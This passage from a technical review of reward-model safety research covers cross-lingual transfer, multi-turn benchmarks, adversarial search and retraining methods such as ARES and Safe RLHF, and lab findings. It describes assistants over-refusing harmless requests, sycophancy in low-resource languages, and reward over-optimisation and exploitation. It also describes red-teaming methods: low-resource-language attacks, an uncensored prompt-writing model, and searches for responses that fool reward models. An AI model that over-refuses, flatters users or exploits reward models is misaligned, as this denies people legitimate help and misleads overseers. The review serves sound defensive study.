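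The difference was much larger on RTP-LX, a test of judging toxic text in 27 languages. On F1, which balances missed toxic text against false alarms, Qwen3-14B scored 78.4, the English-only version 79.4 and the multilingual version 90.2. However, the multilingual training set drew heavily on the safety dataset PolyGuardMix, so the gain may come from more safety examples rather than more languages. Among the four-billion-parameter versions, the English-only model scored 87.5 and the multilingual one 88.2.

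*CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, beat the models in the original M-RewardBench study. More than 95% of the preference data used to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 models is in English, so a classifier can do well in many languages with very few preference pairs in those languages if its starting model is good enough.

### Reward gaps in six languages

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured something related in three finished assistants. They didn't use a separate reward model. For each request x, they took a safe reply and an unsafe one and calculated

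reward gap = (1/length of safe reply) × log P(safe reply given x) − (1/length of unsafe reply) × log P(unsafe reply given x)

where P is the probability that the assistant gives to the whole reply, and length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Dividing by length keeps a long reply from looking improbable only because it is long. Llama 3.1's gap in English was 1.58, and exp(1.58) is about 4.9, so a typical token of the safe reply was almost five times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, which makes the safe reply's tokens only 5% more probable.

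The team translated 100 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into each language. It also measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got past the assistant's safeguards.

| Language | Llama 3.1 gap | Llama 3.1 attack success | Gemma 2 gap | Gemma 2 attack success | Qwen 2.5 gap | Qwen 2.5 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
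| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

For each assistant, attacks mostly succeed more often in languages where the gap is smaller. Qwen 2.5, which was built for both English and Chinese, has a large gap in both languages, while the two English-centred assistants have a large gap only in English. But a developer's main languages usually dominate both pretraining and safety training, so these figures can't show which one matters. An assistant with little knowledge of Swahili may also be less confident about all Swahili text, which would shrink the gap regardless of its safety training.

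As a remedy, the team trained the assistants on the same 100 pairs in English and six other languages. Its method pushed the safe reply above the unsafe one and also pushed the gap between them in each language towards the English gap. On one set of attacks, this cut the success rate against Llama 3.1 in Swahili from 37.8% to 10.8%, while ordinary DPO on the same pairs left it at 37.1%. On a second set, the rate was 48.6% before training, 18.2% after DPO and 5.4% after the new method. Pretraining had therefore given Llama 3.1 enough Swahili to make use of a few hundred short examples, though the earlier Llama 2 may not have had enough Kamba or Igbo.

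### Reward models that work in other languages

The best evidence that reward models can transfer between languages comes from Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*. They trained a separate reward model on summaries in each of six languages (English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese), starting from the same multilingual language model. They then used each one to improve a system that wrote summaries in a different language. They did the same for general conversation in English, Spanish and Russian.

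The researchers used the reward model's scores either for reinforcement learning or for best-of-n, in which the system writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Judges compared the new answers with answers from the system before any reward model was involved, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. For the best combinations of languages, human judges preferred the new answers in more than 70% of comparisons. For best-of-n summaries, an LLM judge preferred the new answers in 58.8% of comparisons, averaged over all 30 pairings of different languages. Training a new reward model on preference data machine-translated into the target language did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

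In some cases, a reward model from another language worked better than one trained in the target language. The team's explanation is that a reward model learns accidental patterns in its own language, such as giving higher scores to certain words, and a system writing in that language can exploit them. A system writing in Turkish can't exploit a German reward model's higher scores for certain German words. The team tested this by predicting each reward model's scores from the words in the text alone. The words explained 65% of the variation when a reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another one, so the support for this explanation is slight.

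Pairwise accuracy would have made these reward models look much worse. Some of the conversation reward models did worse than always picking the longer answer, or always picking the shorter one. The Vietnamese summary model did about as well on Vietnamese summaries as always giving the more common label. Human annotators also disagree a lot on this data, so no reward model could have scored very high.

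Such a weak reward model can still help. Suppose it picks the better of two answers 60% of the time. The better of two random answers beats a third random answer with probability 2/3, and the worse one beats it with probability 1/3. The chosen answer therefore wins 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3, or 53% of the time. Choosing among more answers usually raises this, but a perfect reward model would have reached 67% with just two. A win rate above 50% therefore shows that the scores are usable, but not that they are as good as they could be.

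In both of this study's tasks, the same qualities make an answer good in every language. None of the training data was designed to include hostile requests, and all the languages have a fair amount of text. The researchers expect weaker transfer for questions that depend on culture, and acknowledge that the pattern might differ for reward models trained in languages with less text.

Training a model to avoid toxic text in one language can also reduce toxicity in others. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained five kinds of language model with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then tested the models in 17 languages, using opening lines that tend to draw out toxic text and sampling 25 continuations of each. The share of openings that led to at least one toxic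 continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3. The larger models improved less, probably because the team adjusted under 2% of their parameters.

The researchers also found how training on English could affect Korean or Spanish. Some of the network's neurons respond to toxic openings in many languages and make toxic words in many languages more likely. DPO on English pairs made these neurons less active, so toxicity fell in all 17 languages. The experiment had no separate reward model, but it shows that a preference learned from English pairs can apply to other languages.

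### Why transfer succeeds or fails

According to the formula from Razin and colleagues given earlier, training on one pair changes the score of an unseen response in proportion to the overlap between the hidden representations of the pair and the response. If the network represents "this reply is insulting" with the same numbers in English and Spanish, training on English pairs will also lower the scores of Spanish insults. If its representation of a Kamba insult doesn't overlap with its representation of an English one, the Kamba insult's score won't change, and accuracy in Kamba will stay near 50%.

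Li, Yong and Bach tested how well each model could match sentences with their translations by comparing its hidden representations of them. The better a model matched English with another language, the more English preference training reduced toxicity in that language. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which the researchers think are less well aligned with English because the model had less pretraining text in them. Wu and colleagues looked for simpler predictors of transfer, including grammatical similarity and the amount of pretraining text, and found none that worked. But their six languages were all fairly well supported, which left little variation to explain.

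Transfer also depends on the kind of judgement. A network can recognise toxicity, such as an insult, from the words of the reply alone, but deciding whether to refuse depends on the request as well. This difference may explain the finding, in earlier work cited by Li, Yong and Bach, that training assistants in English to refuse malicious instructions carries over poorly to other languages, including Chinese, which has plenty of text.

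Tests of finished assistants also suggest that transfer depends on how well the developer supported a language. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six assistants in 38 languages for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. They recorded which of two fixed replies, one agreeing with the user and one not, each assistant gave a higher probability per token. This is close to a pairwise accuracy test, but it uses the assistant's probabilities instead of a reward model's scores.

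All six assistants preferred the agreeing reply more often in languages almost absent from instruction training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 points for Sarvam-M, which was built for particular low-resource languages. In low-resource languages as a group, Sarvam-M was one point less sycophantic than in high-resource languages, and Gemma 3 was 0.8 points more sycophantic. Extra support for a language can therefore remove most of the added sycophancy without helping languages that lack that support. Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 had specialised tokenizers, specialised training data, or both, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference pairs.

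In Qwen 2.5, the gap between high-resource and nearly absent languages was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 points on dangerous ones such as illegal activities, so hostile topics weren't its main source.

The direction of the error can also differ between assistants. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated several safety tests, including XSTest, into 11 languages. Outside English, Llama 3.1 8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages. A single accuracy figure on mixed safety pairs would hide this difference. They also found that 1.2% of the translations they audited were still in English despite passing their format checks. Untranslated text makes transfer look better than it is, and garbled translations make it look worse.

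### Accuracy at each turn of a conversation

In a long conversation, each reply depends on what came before it. Bai and colleagues checked whether their reward models got worse as conversations went on. Accuracy was slightly higher on the first turn and almost constant after that. The reward models had trained on conversations of the same kind, so this wasn't a test of transfer. It shows that a reward model can judge later turns when its training data includes them, but not how well one trained only on single exchanges would judge them.

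Reward models are likely to have trouble with longer conversations. A request spread over several messages may have no single message that looks harmful, so the reward model has to combine them to see what the user wants. It also has to notice which earlier details still apply, since users change their minds and correct themselves. Even a large dataset covers only a small part of the possible conversations. If each message were one of just ten kinds, there would be 100,000 possible sequences of five messages.

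A fault can also occur early in a conversation and affect everything after it. Most multi-turn preference pairs differ only in the last reply, so they don't cover this case.

Tests that use only opening messages can miss such faults, so *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, includes 229 real conversations in which the first violation came after the first exchange. It tests assistants, not reward models, but a reward model used to train assistants would also have to score those later replies.

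### Reward-model tests on multi-turn dialogue

Few tests of reward models use multi-turn conversations, and even fewer cover multi-turn safety. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark with six earlier ones. Four of the six had no multi-turn context, and another had it only in part.

In *MUSIC*, Li and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind ran the closest thing to a training experiment. They trained one reward model on about 73,000 ordinary pairs, most of them single exchanges or conversations that differed only in the last reply. They trained a second on the same pairs plus about 31,000 pairs of conversations that differed over several turns.

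The researchers made each pair of longer conversations by taking the opening of an existing conversation and having one language model play the user and another the assistant for up to five more turns. In one copy, the assistant answered normally. In the other, it answered a slightly different question at each turn, so its replies looked good but didn't fit what the user had asked. The first copy counted as better without anyone having to label it.

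In the test, each of the two reward models picked the best of two, four or eight replies at each turn of a three-turn conversation. An LLM judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, preferred the conversations guided by the second reward model, and its lead generally grew with the number of replies to choose from. That fits the weak hypothesis. But the second reward model was also trained on about 40% more distinct pairs, and it scored higher than the first on single-turn tests too, with 87.2% against 85.7% on RewardBench overall and 82.5% against 78.6% on the benchmark's reasoning questions. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having more data of any kind. The judge may also have favoured a reward model trained on its own style, because Gemini 1.5 Pro had written the added conversations.

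Other tests show that reward models have difficulty with conversations, but don't establish why. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) includes one test on helpfulness and another built from 80 multi-turn question sets. The multi-turn test was harder, and combining several reward models didn't improve reliability on it.

Length alone may explain part of the difficulty. *LongRM* (2025) found that most reward models did well on questions about a single document of under 1,000 tokens, with the best scoring nearly 100%, but all of them fell below 50% at 4,000 tokens. In *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), which includes a task on understanding multi-turn dialogue, most models stayed above 50% up to 64,000 tokens. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, only two models stayed above 50% at most lengths. The two tests use different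 tasks and models, so the length at which accuracy collapses isn't a fixed property of reward models.

Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark from Wang and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on safety. It compares records of AI agents, assistants that can use tools such as a search engine or a calendar over many steps. In the safety part, the better record contains a good refusal. In the worse one, the agent may comply, refuse only after giving some help, or refuse something harmless. Some cases begin with several ordinary technical requests before turning harmful.

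Six classifier reward models scored between 49% and 59% on these pairs, and three generative reward models scored between 57% and 62%. General LLM judges ranged from 41% to 85%, with GPT-5 scoring highest. The classifiers did much better elsewhere in the benchmark. One of them, a Skywork model, scored 75% on judging whether an agent had recovered well from an error, but 57% on safety.

The safety part has only 51 pairs, so guessing would score between about 36% and 64% on it 95% of the time. None of the classifiers can be distinguished from guessing, but the best of them could have a true accuracy of 65% or even 70%. GPT-5's 85% is clearly above chance. Two human annotators agreed closely on these pairs, so the low scores don't come from unclear labels.

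Length is also an unlikely explanation. The preferred records averaged about 1,200 tokens and the rejected ones about 2,200, and accuracy across the whole benchmark stayed fairly stable up to 4,000. However, a reward model that had learned to favour longer replies would score lower on this test, because the rejected records were longer.

Wang and colleagues also found that some evaluators wrongly preferred an agent that said it lacked the tools for a harmful task over one that refused on principle, perhaps because the first seemed more open about its limits. Evaluators also often failed to penalise a violation at the end of a long record if the earlier steps had gone well. A score for the whole record can hide such a violation, because several helpful steps may outweigh a harmful one.

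## Adversarial search for reward-model errors, followed by retraining

Plan-RewardBench and the other tests described so far can only reveal errors on prompts that their makers thought to include. An adversarial search looks for new prompts on which a particular reward model fails. Developers can then turn these prompts into preference pairs and retrain the model. Because the model had handled such prompts badly, comparing its accuracy before and after retraining also provides evidence about the weak hypothesis, that scores are worse on kinds of prompt missing from the training data.

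### How ARES finds and sorts failures

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched for faults in a reward model and an assistant at the same time, then retrained both. The assistant was Qwen3-1.7B, which the team had already trained with RLHF on HelpSteer2. The reward model was a four-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

A third model, which the team calls the Safety Mentor, writes the hostile prompts. It has eight billion parameters, and other developers had modified it so that it rarely refuses. For each prompt, a program picks a harmful topic, a user identity, a task and a justification for the request, each from its own list. (Meta's annotators combined two such lists for Llama 2-Chat.) The mentor writes a prompt that fits the combination, along with one harmful and one safe response. The team then keeps only the prompts that ShieldGemma, a safety filter,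 rates as harmful.

Next, the assistant answers the prompt, and an LLM judge grades the answer from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5 (instructions a child could use to commit a crime). Separately, the reward model scores the mentor's two responses, and it fails if it gives the harmful one a high score. These two results determine which model the prompt is used to retrain.

| What failed | Reward model's score for harmful text | Assistant's answer | Used to retrain |
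|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | High | Safe | Reward model |
| Assistant only | Low | Harmful | Assistant |
| Both | High | Harmful | Both |

If the assistant writes harmful answers and the reward model gives them high scores, RLHF has no signal to correct the assistant.

For the first 500 rounds, every item on a list is equally likely to come up. After that, each failure raises the weight of the items that led to it:

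new weight = min(0.15, old weight × (1 + 0.2 × j/5 + 0.2 × min(r/40, 1)))

Here j is the judge's grade and r is the reward model's score. An item with a weight of 0.05 that leads to a grade of 5 and a score of 20 gets a new weight of 0.05 × 1.3, or 0.065. The program also raises the weight of the item's category, so that related items come up more often, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The r term is questionable because nothing in training makes a reward model's scores comparable between prompts. Some prompts will get a bigger boost only because the model scores every response to them highly.

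The search ran until it had found 4,000 failures. It succeeded in 63.5% of attempts, which implies about 6,300 attempts, and took nine hours on eight GPUs.

The team retrained the reward model first, since the assistant learns whatever the reward model scores highly. Each new preference pair ranked a safe response above a harmful one. The team mixed these pairs with HelpSteer2, to preserve general ability, and FalseReject, to reduce over-refusal. They then trained the assistant on the prompts it had failed and the same two datasets, using the repaired reward model to score its answers.

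### What changed in the reward model

Liang and colleagues tested the reward model on RewardBench before and after the repair. None of these test pairs came from the search.

| RewardBench safety subset | Correct choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 99.0% | 100% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 99.0% | 100% |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refusal | 95.5% | 100% |
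| XSTest, safe prompts | Answer | 95.2% | 93.4% |
| Published average | | 93.2% | 97.6% |

The two averages aren't quite comparable, because 93.2% matches an average that weights all pairs equally, while 97.6% matches one that weights all subsets equally. Weighting pairs equally gives about 96.8% after the repair, so the gain is about 3.6 points, not 4.4.

Most of the gain came from Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that an assistant should decline, where the percentages work out to 29 errors before the repair and seven after. Across all 740 safety pairs, the model made about 50 errors before the repair, 38 of them on requests that an assistant should refuse. It made about 24 afterward, about 17 of them on safe prompts.

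Every new pair taught the model to prefer a safe response to a harmful one, so a general shift towards refusals would explain much of this pattern, but not all of it. With XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts weighted equally, accuracy rose from about 95.4% to 96.7%, so the model also got slightly better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Accuracy on chat and reasoning pairs changed by less than half a point.

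These results support the weak hypothesis, but the experiment lacked a proper control. Training a second reward model on the same number of extra ordinary pairs would have shown how much of the 16-point gain on Do-Not-Answer came from the hostile prompts. The results count against the strong hypothesis, because the starting model was right on 93.2% of the pairs before it trained on any prompts from the search.

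Such a specific weakness is a little surprising in a model trained on 26 million pairs, especially since its developers had also trained it on its own mistakes. In each of eight rounds, Liu and colleagues tested an early reward model on pairs that people had checked. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved the eight most similar pairs from a pool of public data, and language models labelled those for the next round. If the model got a pair right and gave the correct answer probability p, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a 60% prediction brought in four pairs and a 90% prediction brought in one.

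This loop retrieves published prompts and has no attacker to write new ones. It searches only for prompts similar to those in the human-checked pairs that the reward model got wrong. If those pairs included few questions like the ones in Do-Not-Answer, the loop was unlikely to search for more of them.

### Repairing the assistant alone, or both models

The team also measured how often the assistant responded safely to two public sets of harmful requests, StrongReject and HarmBench. A response counted as safe only if the judge graded it 0.

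| Training after the first RLHF run | New safety data | StrongReject | HarmBench | Safe XSTest prompts wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Assistant only | 3,000 prompts from the search | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Both models | 10,800 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Both models | 4,000 samples from the search | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Repairing both the reward model and the assistant gave a HarmBench score of 0.95, against 0.86 for repairing the assistant alone, but the run that repaired both also used more data. A smaller run that repaired both with only 2,000 samples scored 0.91, so the extra data can't explain the whole gain. Repairing the reward model probably added at least 0.05, though the margin is uncertain because the paper doesn't report the spread across training runs.

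In Liang and colleagues' experiments, training the assistant on the unrepaired reward model improved its scores from 0.75 to 0.86 on HarmBench and from 0.79 to 0.94 on StrongReject, presumably because the reward model already ranked most refusals correctly. These results are milder than their claim that such training would keep reinforcing unsafe behaviour.

The comparison with PKU-SafeRLHF can't by itself show that choosing prompts well matters more than having many, because the response pairs also differed. Every pair from the search sets a safe response against a harmful one, whereas pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF don't have to. Another experiment gives cleaner evidence. The team drew items from the lists uniformly throughout, without raising any weights, and the repaired assistant scored 0.88 on HarmBench and 0.91 on StrongReject. The kind of pair was the same as in the weighted search, so concentrating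 on prompts that exposed failures seems to have improved the scores by six or seven points.

### Over-refusal and the second search

Leaving FalseReject out of the mixture raised the assistant's rate of wrong refusals on XSTest from 0.10 to 0.19, while its safety score on StrongReject rose only from 0.97 to 0.99. This matches the harmful-only row of the worked example. Leaving out HelpSteer2 also raised the rate of wrong refusals, to 0.14, and lowered the assistant's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 0.56 to 0.51.

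The search looks only for harmful requests that the models handle badly, not for harmless requests on which the reward model prefers a refusal. The harmless prompts in the mixture come from an existing dataset. Most of the repaired reward model's remaining errors on RewardBench were on safe prompts, so a search for mishandled harmless requests would probably find more to fix than another search for harmful ones.

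After the repair, the team ran the search again and found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. Both rates count failures by either the assistant or the reward model, so they don't measure how often the reward model was wrong. The assistant may have caused most of the failures in the first search. Before the repair, it responded safely to only 28% of the prompts in a separate red-teaming set, whereas the reward model was right on most of RewardBench. The second search also used the same approach that had produced the training data, and a different attacker might well find failures in more than 4.3% of attempts.

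The team reports that the remaining failures often involved ambiguous requests, where people could disagree about the right response. It argues that removing these failures would make the assistant refuse too much, and that an automated method should target only clear failures. That is reasonable for a method whose training pairs always prefer the safe response, but it leaves boundary prompts for people to judge using a written rule.

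ARES also covers only single messages, so it doesn't supply the missing multi-turn pairs described earlier. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss harms that emerge over a long conversation, and that they didn't design it for tool use or some specialised attacks on language models.

### How far to trust the judge

The quality of an automated search depends on the judge, the model that decides what counts as a failure. Three security researchers checked 100 of the responses the judge had graded. They agreed with every grade of 0 and with 96% of the higher grades. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with 98% of the grades of 0 and 97% of the higher grades.

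Those figures show that the judge can recognise a refusal. They are weaker evidence that refusing was right, because the judge's instructions state in advance that the assistant should not comply. The ShieldGemma filter determines which requests should be refused. If it lets a harmless request through, a helpful answer counts as a failure and the reward model trains on a pair that labels the refusal as better.

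The team points out that the assistant trains on the reward model's scores, not the judge's grades, which avoids a circular process. But the judge still affects training, because it decides which of the assistant's answers are harmful and therefore become the rejected answers in new pairs. The same kind of judge also produced the HarmBench and StrongReject figures, so the RewardBench results, which don't depend on it, are stronger evidence.

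*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an automated search called Rainbow Teaming, which used a reward model to estimate how likely an assistant's response was to be unsafe and kept the prompts with the highest estimates. Some of those prompts had fooled the reward model instead of getting an unsafe response from the assistant. ARES also favours whatever its judge grades as harmful, so it is open to the same problem, although the human check found little sign of it.

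Other methods train an attacker and an assistant against each other, and these also depend on an outside evaluator. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a reward model or classifier to decide whether the attacker's request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a judge that compares two responses instead of scoring each one, because absolute scores are inconsistent between contexts and easier to exploit. Both methods improve the assistant, but unlike ARES, neither repairs the evaluator, so any blind spot in it remains throughout training.

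### The earlier cycle in Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* had already used a cycle of attack and retraining in 2023, with people doing the work that ARES gives to models. It started from Alpaca-7B and trained three successive assistants, Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. In each round, the latest assistant wrote three to six responses to each prompt, crowdworkers labelled them, and the researchers trained new preference models and then a new assistant.

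The prompts for the first round came mostly from public safety datasets. By the end of that round, the assistant handled many of them well, so they were less useful for further training. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the newest assistant themselves and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. In one type of failure, the assistant refused the request but gave harmful details while explaining why. A reward model trained only on comparisons between plain refusals and full compliance might score such responses incorrectly.

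The cycle also avoids two gaps described earlier. The preference pairs always include responses from the latest assistant, whereas most of Anthropic's red-teaming comparisons involved an early one. The preference pairs and the assistant's training use the same prompts, so the preference models don't have to score answers to kinds of prompts they weren't trained on.

Each round produces two preference models. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The other, called a cost model, learns from the harmlessness rankings and gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Its penalty for one pair is

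−ln σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − ln σ(s₁ × C(y₁)) − ln σ(s₂ × C(y₂))

where y₁ is the more harmful response, C is the cost score, and s is +1 for a response that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Suppose both responses in a pair are harmful, as in much of Anthropic's red-teaming data. Scores of 2 and 1 give a total penalty of about 0.75, while scores of −1 and −2 give about 3.75. An ordinary reward model's penalty would be 0.31 in both cases, because the gap between the scores is 1 each time. The cost model therefore learns that both responses are unacceptable, even though the pair contains no refusal. The labels also give its scores a common zero point, so a given score means roughly the same thing on different prompts.

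The assistant then trains to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. The training objective is the reward minus λ times the cost, and λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. The team compared this with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the middle weights still did worse than the adjustable λ. One weakness is that the limit applies to an average, so with a limit of 0, three responses with a cost of −2 each can offset a harmful one with a cost of 6.

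The cost model labelled responses as safe or harmful with 95.6% accuracy in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. Each round's model was tested on data from that round, so the drop probably reflects harder prompts and subtler responses and doesn't show that the models got worse. To measure what the new prompts contributed, the team would have had to test the first cost model on the second round's data, but it published no such test.

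Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The evaluation included a tenth of the red-teaming prompts from each round, which were held out of training. The drop came from all three rounds of labelling and training, and red-team prompts were only a small part of the data, so their share of the improvement is unknown. Like ARES, the cycle covered only single-turn conversations.

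### Searching for odd responses instead

Safe RLHF and ARES search for prompts. Other methods keep their existing prompts and search for responses that a reward model scores wrongly, such as nonsense with a high score. An assistant can drift towards such responses during training, which is the over-optimisation problem described earlier. These methods address response coverage, and their success doesn't show how well the reward model handles unfamiliar prompts.

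Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, applied the REFORM method to reward models trained on Anthropic's data and on BeaverTails. They added about 10% more pairs, made from altered responses that the reward model had scored wrongly. The retrained models handled surface changes such as padding and misspelling better on average. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, or three and nine fewer correct pairs out of 512. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim general robustness, since no search through text can cover every possible failure.

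*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind called Adv-RM. Human judges confirmed that it had fooled three leading reward models in 79% to 100% of the sampled cases, with responses that were badly written or partly meaningless. The team then added about 1,000 examples found by Adv-RM to the training data for smaller reward models. Assistants trained with the new reward models could go two to three times as many steps before their quality began to fall. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples resembled one another.

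| Method | Source of the prompts | Source of the responses | What the new data retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Researchers attacking the latest assistant | The latest assistant | Reward model, cost model and assistant |
| ARES | A helper model | The helper model and the assistant | Reward model and assistant |
| Error-driven loop from Liu and colleagues | Public datasets | The same datasets | Reward model |
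| REFORM | Existing safety datasets | A search for wrongly scored variants | Reward model |
| Adv-RM | Existing ordinary prompts | A search for bad responses with high scores | Reward model |

Adv-RM barely changed accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs, which went from 85.4% to 85.1%, as one would expect from a method that adds no hostile prompts. ARES, in contrast, raised accuracy on the same pairs by several points.

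The reward model reached 85.4% even though Bukharin and colleagues trained it on HelpSteer2, which has few prompts that call for a refusal. Some of the starting model's safety training seems to have carried over, as with the HelpSteer3 models. The 85.4% is probably slightly inflated, because the team also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each reward model to keep.

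## Effects on the trained assistant and what laboratories report

A reward model's mistakes do harm only if they change how the assistant behaves. They may have no effect if the assistant never writes the kind of response that the reward model misjudges, or if earlier training already taught it to refuse. The best evidence of their effect comes from laboratories that trained assistants on different data and compared the results.

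### Assistants trained for helpfulness alone

Bai and colleagues trained some assistants with reward models that had learned only from helpfulness comparisons, and others with reward models that had also learned from red-teaming comparisons. Crowdworkers then talked to the assistants and compared their replies. The helpfulness-only assistants were far easier to red-team, while the others were still very helpful and much less harmful. This matches the reward models' accuracy, but neither result shows whether the prompts or the label rule made the difference.

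Bai and colleagues point out that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size when a prompt told it to be as biased as possible. It had become better at following instructions, including instructions to produce harmful text.

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI later ran RLHF with their helpful-only reward model, whose scores hadn't separated a perfect refusal from a reply with disallowed content. They tested the resulting assistant on 790 unsafe prompts from the WildChat logs. By their own automated measure, about 31% of its replies contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% for an assistant also trained on human-labelled safety data. With Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, the figures were 14% and 1%.

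But helpful-only RLHF didn't make the assistant more dangerous. In the team's medium-sized models, it raised the share of replies without disallowed content from 71.1% to 84.9% (two column headings appear to be swapped in the appendix table that gives these figures). Mu and colleagues suspect that helpfulness data rewards politeness, which may be correlated with safety. Human safety data raised the share to 99.3%, so in this case the missing prompts left the assistant less safe than it could have been.

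Some gaps in prompt coverage do no visible damage. Bai and colleagues never asked crowdworkers to test programming, so their preference data had almost no code in it. When they ran RLHF on models already trained on Python code, the smaller models got worse at a standard programming test but the larger ones improved, probably because they had become better at following instructions in general. The reward models also had some exposure to code, because the language models' pretraining data included it.

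### Over-optimised harmlessness

Adding hostile prompts to the data can make an assistant overly cautious. Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their assistants gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. For example, the assistants recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

To find out why, the team tracked the reward model's scores on held-out prompts during training. The assistant's scores on red-teaming prompts climbed to the upper end of the range found in the comparison data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed well inside that range. The team concluded that it had over-optimised the assistant for harmlessness and under-optimised it for helpfulness.

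Harmlessness is easier to learn because a reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on almost any red-teaming prompt. The assistant only has to recognise harmful requests, whereas helpfulness requires a different reply to each question. A better response to a harmful request would explain the problem and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, which the team calls "hostage negotiation". But the crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply, so the data had few such replies after the first turn, and the reward model had little basis for scoring them above a flat refusal.

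The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the RLHF stage, without changing the preference pairs. The mixture of prompts therefore matters both when training the reward model and when training the assistant with it.

### Llama 2's two reward models

A single reward model for both goals has to pick the better reply and also tell hostile prompts from ordinary ones. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, give this as a likely reason why Meta's separate safety and helpfulness reward models each did best on their own kind of data. Meta then combined the two scores with a rule:

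R(p, g) = S(p, g) if prompt p is tagged as risky, or if S(p, g) < 0.15

R(p, g) = H(p, g) otherwise

Here g is the assistant's reply, and S and H are its safety and helpfulness scores, each between 0 and 1. Meta rescaled the result before training and subtracted a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

Meta published two replies on which the reward models disagreed, chosen to illustrate the conflict. The last two columns apply the rule to them.

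| Request | Reply | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward if tagged | Reward if not tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How Ponzi schemes work and how to set one up | Full explanation | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| How to sell customers cars that don't run | Refusal | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

In both cases the tag decides the outcome. The threshold of 0.15 is a fallback for untagged prompts, and it catches only the replies that the safety model scores lowest. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe replies scored above it. The rule therefore depends on how well the tags cover risky prompts, because an unsafe reply that scored above 0.15 on an untagged prompt would receive its helpfulness score.

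Meta also measured the effect of adversarial prompts in RLHF by comparing an intermediate assistant trained on them with one trained without them. The assistant trained on adversarial prompts had higher safety scores, with fewer replies scoring near zero, and about the same helpfulness scores.

In a larger experiment, the team kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data raised the average safety score substantially and gradually removed the worst replies, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat. The same two reward models produced these scores, so the experiment couldn't reveal faults that they shared with the assistants.

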